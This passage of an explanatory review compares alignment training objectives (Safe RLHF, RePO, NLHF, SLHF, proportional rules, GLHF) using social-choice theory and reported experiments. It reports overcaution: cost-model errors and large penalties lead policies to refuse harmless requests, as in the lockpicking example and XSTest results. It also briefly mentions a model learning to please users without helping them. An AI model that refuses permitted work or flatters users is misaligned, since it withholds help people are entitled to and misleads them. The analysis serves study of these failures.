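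Such errors can matter even when they are rare, because training favours responses with high reward and low cost, and a harmful answer that the cost model misses has both. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the cost models of the second and third rounds got about one safety label in seven wrong, although these mistakes include safe responses scored as unsafe. Human judgement of the trained policy is therefore more reliable evidence of safety. Evaluators found that the share of harmful responses fell from 53.1% to 2.45%, but this result covers only the kinds of request they tried.

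Two teams also report very different results for the Peking cost model. Peng and colleagues found that it rated 90.6% of Safe RLHF's responses safe. Pandit and colleagues report that it rated only 94 of 1,000 safe, although human experts confirmed at least 714 of the same responses as safe. The difference in prompts hardly seems enough to explain the gap. The teams may have used different versions of the model or read its scores differently.

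### Needless refusals

An error in the other direction makes a policy refuse harmless requests. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock. The answer said that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and recommended calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model gave it a cost of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. They argue that the model's scores depend more on alarming words than on meaning.

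The Safe RLHF objective can encourage refusals even when the cost model is right. For example, if a refusal has a cost of −2 and safe partial help has a cost of −1, the refusal earns more credit for safety, and at a multiplier above 2 the extra credit outweighs the reward for helping. RePO removes this credit. However, if the cost model mistakenly gives partial help a cost of +0.1, RePO's multiplier keeps rising, and above 20 the policy prefers to refuse. Only the reward model discourages refusals, so much depends on how labelers rate the helpfulness of polite refusals.

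A large fixed penalty has a similar effect. When Pandit and colleagues set λ to 30, their cost model classified all of CS-RLHF's responses as safe, but many safe and useful answers became much less helpful. With λ between 3 and 10, the policy stayed more helpful but still gave many unsafe answers to prompts designed to get around safeguards.

XSTest measures needless refusals more directly. Its 450 prompts mix harmful requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words. Human judges found that the Safe RLHF policy correctly answered 221 of the harmless prompts and the CS-RLHF policy 225. The Safe RLHF cost model's supposed sensitivity to keywords therefore barely increased its policy's refusals on this test.

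### Who sets the limit

Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first round of their experiment and −3 in the other two. A limit of −3 has no obvious meaning for a user, because the same average harm score can come from many different shares of harmful responses. A developer who wants at most one harmful response in a thousand would have to find a suitable limit by experiment.

The zero point is also a human decision. A data company recruited about 200 candidate labellers, and the 70 who qualified had to match the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time. Since the 14 categories include political controversy, labellers who read the guidelines strictly could mark a neutral summary of a disputed election as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues used a different rule for CS-RLHF, labelling any information that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. Under that rule,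 a chemistry teacher and a poisoner who ask the same question should get the same refusal.

Some newer methods let whoever deploys the model choose how strictly to limit harm. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a medical service might accept almost no harmful responses while a general assistant allows more. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model's weights fixed and balances reward against cost during generation. The cost model still determines what counts as harm, and researchers often reuse an existing one. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains a small language model with the reward and cost models that the Peking team released for Safe RLHF.

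## How the objectives serve a population that disagrees

One model usually answers everybody, so its training objective is also a rule for collective choice. People might want such a rule to give answers with high average value, respect a clear majority favourite, and give minorities a share of the answers. They might also want its answer to stay the same when somebody adds an option or collects slightly different data. No rule can meet all of these requirements, and the objectives differ in which ones they fail.

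### Average utility

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a method can lose because it receives only comparisons. In their model, each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y' with probability σ(b · (u(y) − u(y'))). Each person therefore follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but the population as a whole may not. The number b sets how sharply choices follow utilities. At b = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 99.3% of the time, and a response worth 0.1 over one worth 0 62% of the time.

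The *distortion* of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. The definition assumes unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half of the best possible average utility.

No method can reach 1 if each person supplies one comparison. In one example with b = 5, 19.9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The special answer is worth 0.199 on average and each of the others 0.080. But the minority almost always picks the special answer, while the majority rejects it only 62% of the time, so the special answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two other answers also split evenly. The special answer therefore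 can't be distinguished from the others using the data, and if there are many answers, a method will hardly ever pick it by chance.

The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens. A utility difference of 1 is ten times as large as a difference of 0.1, but it moves the vote only four times as far from an even split. As the majority's small utility shrinks towards zero, the ratio in this example rises from 2.48 to

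(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)),

which is 2.53 at b = 5. Even the best method may therefore secure only about 39% of the achievable average utility. For large b the bound is close to b/2.

NLHF reaches this bound, and the proof is short. Write U(π) for a policy's average utility and ℓ for (σ(b) − 1/2)/b, the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and b. The slope is steepest at 0, where it is 1/4. From these two slopes, Gölz and colleagues show that for any two policies

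p(π ≻ π') − 1/2 ≤ b · ( U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π') ).

Now let π be the NLHF policy and π' the policy with the highest average utility. No policy beats π, so the left side is at least 0, and U(π) is at least 4ℓ times U(π'). At b = 5, 4ℓ is 0.39. The result still holds with a KL limit or penalty, as long as the benchmark is the best policy that is no further from the reference policy than π is.

RLHF has weaker guarantees than NLHF. Without a KL limit, its distortion is more than 2.53 and at most 6.42 at b = 5, and for large b it is at least about b, twice the figure for NLHF. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in b.

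The exponential case involves three responses, D, E and F. At b = 5, suppose 97% of people value F at 1, D at 0.2 and E at 0, while the other 3% value only E, at 1. D is worth 0.194 on average and E 0.03, and people choose D over E 71% of the time. But E wins 3.6% of comparisons against F and D wins 3.2%, so if nearly all the data consists of comparisons with F, the fitted scores put E above D. If the starting model also almost never gives F, the KL limit keeps the policy away from F, and RLHF gives E, which is worth about a sixth as much as D. With a similar population at b = 10, D is worth more than 600 times as much as E.

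This failure occurs only when the comparisons concentrate on a response the starting model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses come from the starting model, as they usually do. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, returns to the exponential result with a version of RLHF that clips the rewards. It focuses on the mismatch between the compared responses and the starting model's own, and describes RLHF in its subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

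The proof for NLHF can also be used to bound the average utility of SLHF. Without KL penalties, the Leader picks the answer whose lowest support against any single rival is highest. If that support is at least 50%, the Leader has the same guarantee as NLHF. If it is 40%, as in the three-group example, the inequality at b = 5 guarantees only 39% of the best average utility, minus 0.08, which may be nothing when every answer has low average utility.

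All these figures are for the least favourable population, not a typical one. If everyone has the same utilities, all three methods find the best answer. Gölz and colleagues consider a case where people pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. This gives b ≈ 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for NLHF, which they regard as reasonable for a worst case. The framework also assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's, and that no answer is worse than a worthless one, which excludes seriously harmful answers.

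### Majority favourites

Without a KL penalty, NLHF follows a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which Kreweras described in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. The margin of y over y' is the share of people who prefer y minus the share who prefer y'. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses whose average margin against every alternative is zero or more.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries partly because of a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no ordinary voting rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Brandl and Brandt showed that if rules may randomise, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets a version of those conditions. NLHF still finds the maximal lottery when people who like two responses equally pick one at random.

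When there is no Condorcet winner, there may still be a group of responses that majorities prefer to all the rest. The *Smith set* is the smallest group of responses such that a majority prefers every member to every response outside the group. A method is *Smith consistent* if it only gives responses from this set. Liu and colleagues proved that NLHF is Smith consistent when no two responses are tied. RLHF is not Smith consistent, since it answers red in the colour example, where the Smith set contains only blue. SLHF is not either, since the Leader answers B in the example with three versions of A, where 60% of people prefer every version to B and the Smith set therefore excludes B.

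In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) examine how much of this depends on using p itself as the payoff in the Nash game by replacing it with a function Ψ(p). The game always finds a Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2 and lower than Ψ(1/2) for every t below it. For continuous Ψ, Smith consistency also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), which keeps the game symmetric.

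The log-odds ln[t/(1 − t)] meet both conditions. With that payoff, the game reduces to RLHF's objective when the Bradley–Terry model holds, and it remains Smith consistent even when the model does not hold. In the three-group example, the resulting policy chooses A 52% of the time, B 19% and C 29%, close to NLHF's 50%, 20% and 30%.

A preference model can be wrong about the size of every majority and still lead to the majority favourite, as long as it correctly predicts which option each majority prefers. A small error won't reverse that prediction when the vote is lopsided, but it can when people split 51 to 49.

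Respecting majorities reduces the variety of a policy's answers. Suppose people prefer one answer to another by 60 to 40. A policy that reflected this division would give the first answer 60% of the time, which Shi and colleagues call *preference matching*. NLHF gives it every time. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff learnable from comparisons guarantees a unique equilibrium matching such a target, even if the population follows the Bradley–Terry model.

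Plain RLHF can match the target in one special case, when the Bradley–Terry model holds, the reference policy gives all responses equal probability, and τ = 1. The exact solution then makes each response's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, which is the target. In practice, the reference policy is far from uniform.

### Added options and changed opinions

If a new response wins no more than half its comparisons with the NLHF policy, that policy remains an equilibrium. In the colour example, adding green can't change the answer. Adding near copies of a response also does little harm. In the example with three versions of A, NLHF gives each version a third of the time and never gives B.

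Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked this on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They drew 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters and trained one copy with PPO and another with the self-play method SPO. When the options were red and blue, both copies learned to answer blue. When green was added, the PPO copy switched to red and the SPO copy kept answering blue. When three voters' preferences formed a cycle, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time, while PPO settled on green, which was no better than the others. The experiment used a single prompt with one-word answers, so it confirms that the algorithms follow the theory but doesn't show that the problem matters in conversation.

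NLHF can produce a response less often after more people come to prefer it, which voting theorists call a failure of *monotonicity*. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. NLHF outputs A 50% of the time, B 17% and C 33%. If another 5% of people come to prefer A to B and nothing else changes, A's share falls to 43% and C's rises to 43%. In a three-way cycle, each response's share depends on the margin between the other two, so A's gain over B benefits C. RLHF's Borda rule is monotonic, although adding options can change how it ranks the existing ones.

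### A share for minorities

A simple way to give minorities their share is to pick a person at random and give that person's favourite answer. Voting theorists call this a *random dictatorship*. In the three-group example, this rule gives A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. Nobody gains by lying about their favourite, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as the main example of a rule with that property.

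Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to run a voting rule that depends on how many people rank each option first. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and nobody puts B first. If half ranks B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, every pair splits evenly again, but half the people put B first.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, look for the closest rule that comparisons do allow. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to its toughest rival. Its worst-case support, the number that the SLHF Leader maximises, is therefore an upper limit on the share of people who rank it first. Their rule gives each response a probability proportional to this limit. With no KL penalties and evenly compared pairs, the methods answer the three earlier examples as follows:

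| Method | Three groups | Colours | Three versions of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | B | Red | Versions of A, with equal scores |
| NLHF | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | Blue | Each version of A 33% |
| SLHF Leader | A | Blue | B |
| Proportional rule | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% | Blue 60%, red 40% | Each version of A 24%, B 29% |

In the first two examples, the proportional rule matches the shares of first choices exactly. In the last example, B gets 29% although 40% of people rank it first, because the limits for the three versions of A add up to more than the 60% who prefer A.

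Kim and colleagues state two axioms. *Population-proportional alignment* requires each response's probability to be at least α times the share of people who rank it first, for some α above zero. *Population-bounded manipulability* limits how much probability a group can gain for its favourite by misreporting the rest of its ranking. RLHF and NLHF violate both axioms, but the proportional rule satisfies them. In the three-group example, A's supporters can gain by misreporting their ranking under RLHF but not under the proportional rule.

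The guarantee on shares weakens as the number of responses, M, grows. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. With 100 responses, the guarantee is at most 2% of a group's fair share.

No rule can both guarantee minorities a share and always give the Condorcet winner. If people split 60–40 between two answers, always giving the winner leaves the minority with no share. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards responses with higher worst-case support. At zero it leaves the proportional rule unchanged, and at its extreme the policy always gives the response with the most worst-case support, which is also the unpenalised SLHF Leader's answer.

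One experiment compared RLHF, NLHF and the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and NLHF chose films that won about 78% and 77% of comparisons with a random film, but α was 0 for both. The proportional rule's choices won 60%, with α at 0.49. When one group lied about its preferences, its favourite's probability rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and less than 0.1 under a slightly sharpened version of the proportional rule.

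The results for language models are less clear. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated preferences among ten colours. The proportional version reached an α of only 0.09, compared with almost 0 for DPO. Its win rate over the starting model was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO. On general instructions, with simulated groups that preferred different styles, α was 0.50 for the proportional version and 0.38 for DPO, and their win rates were within a percentage point of each other. With groups that had different levels of expertise, α was 0.14 and 0.13 respectively. GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the answers in the general-instruction tests, so those measurements are rough.

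Proportional shares, like NLHF's mixture, don't match answers to the people who want them. In the three-group example, both methods give people their first choice 34.5% of the time.

### Axioms in trained reward models

A reward model computes its scores from shared features, so it can violate even *Pareto optimality*, the requirement that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* showed this for scores that are weighted sums of features.

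*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why training can get a comparison wrong even when everyone agrees about it. When voters disagree about most pairs, a large score gap in either direction increases the loss, so the scores stay small. Training then uses its limited room to fit the most common and most distinct comparisons, and may get subtler ones wrong. The failure can still occur with more flexible scoring functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of fixed width whose weights have a suitable upper limit.

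Hollender and Kraiczy show that weighted-sum scores regain Pareto optimality when the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison always differ by the same amount. Even then, the scores may not reproduce the majority's order when one exists. The conditions are idealised, but the result suggests that developers could enforce an axiom through their choice of comparisons. The alternative is to penalise violations in the training loss, but An and Du warn that such soft constraints may fail silently.

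### Where Safe RLHF fits

Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, as the voters. A single reward model could then give a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. Safe RLHF avoids this failure if its reward and cost models each rank their own criterion correctly, because a response with higher reward and lower cost always gets the higher combined score.

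Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from harm, but it doesn't separate groups of labelers who disagree. Its reward model averages their choices about which answer is more helpful, just as RLHF does, and its cost model averages their judgments about harm. If two groups have opposite views of a political joke, the cost model still gives the joke a single cost.

One could combine Safe RLHF with NLHF by replacing the reward model with a preference model for helpfulness and requiring both players to keep their average cost under the limit. Gölz and colleagues note that their bound holds for any closed and convex set of permitted policies, where convex means that a mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. A limit on average cost produces such a set, so for a single prompt the combined method would keep NLHF's guarantee, measured against the most helpful policy that meets the limit.

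The limit can unexpectedly stop a policy from choosing a safe response. Suppose the three-group example is a vote on helpfulness, with a cost of +1 for A and −1 for B and C, and the average cost can be at most −0.2. No policy may then choose A more than 40% of the time, and the equilibrium becomes A 40%, B 60% and C never. C is as safe as B, but its support came mainly from beating A. When A is chosen less often, C loses to B too often to remain in the equilibrium.

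Combining Safe RLHF with SLHF would mean subtracting λ times the cost from the Leader's score for each answer. The Follower would need its own cost limit, or it could revise a safe answer into a harmful one. Either combination could also be hard to train, because both Nash self-play and the updates to λ can cycle.

### Personal answers and public deliberation

The objectives compared so far all produce a single policy for everybody. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how much average utility this can lose. Suppose half the users value only one answer and the other half value only another. Any single policy then has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that is given each user's type can reach 1.

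GLHF learns one policy that depends on which of several overlapping groups a user belongs to, and it needs only one comparison per user. With enough data, no fixed policy within the same KL limit has much of an advantage over it within any group, so every group gets the distortion bound that NLHF guarantees only for the population as a whole. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, that group's distortion approaches 1. The data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but small groups need more.

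Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF, which means it got about 93% and 78% of the achievable utility, respectively. The researchers also prove that the old worst-case bound applies again when group membership gives no information about preferences.

Personalisation works well for coffee, because one person's choice doesn't harm anyone else, but some rules about a model's behaviour have to be the same for everyone. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon shouldn't get them just because people like him prefer them. Personalised answers can also repeat what each group already believes, and the GPT-4o update showed how easily a model can learn to please users without helping them.

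Public discussion is one alternative to counting preferences for those rules. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, cites a proposal that all the groups with a stake should negotiate the standards a model follows. People in a discussion can hear why an answer harms somebody and change their minds, whereas comparisons only record their existing opinions. *Position* itself proposes an objective minimum standard that isn't open to negotiation, and acknowledges that this would override many preferences people actually have.

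Discussion seems best suited to questions that comparisons can't settle, such as what counts as harm in Safe RLHF's labelling guidelines or how large a share a minority should have. It can't cover millions of prompts, and participants may still disagree when it ends. They would then have to vote and choose how to count the votes.
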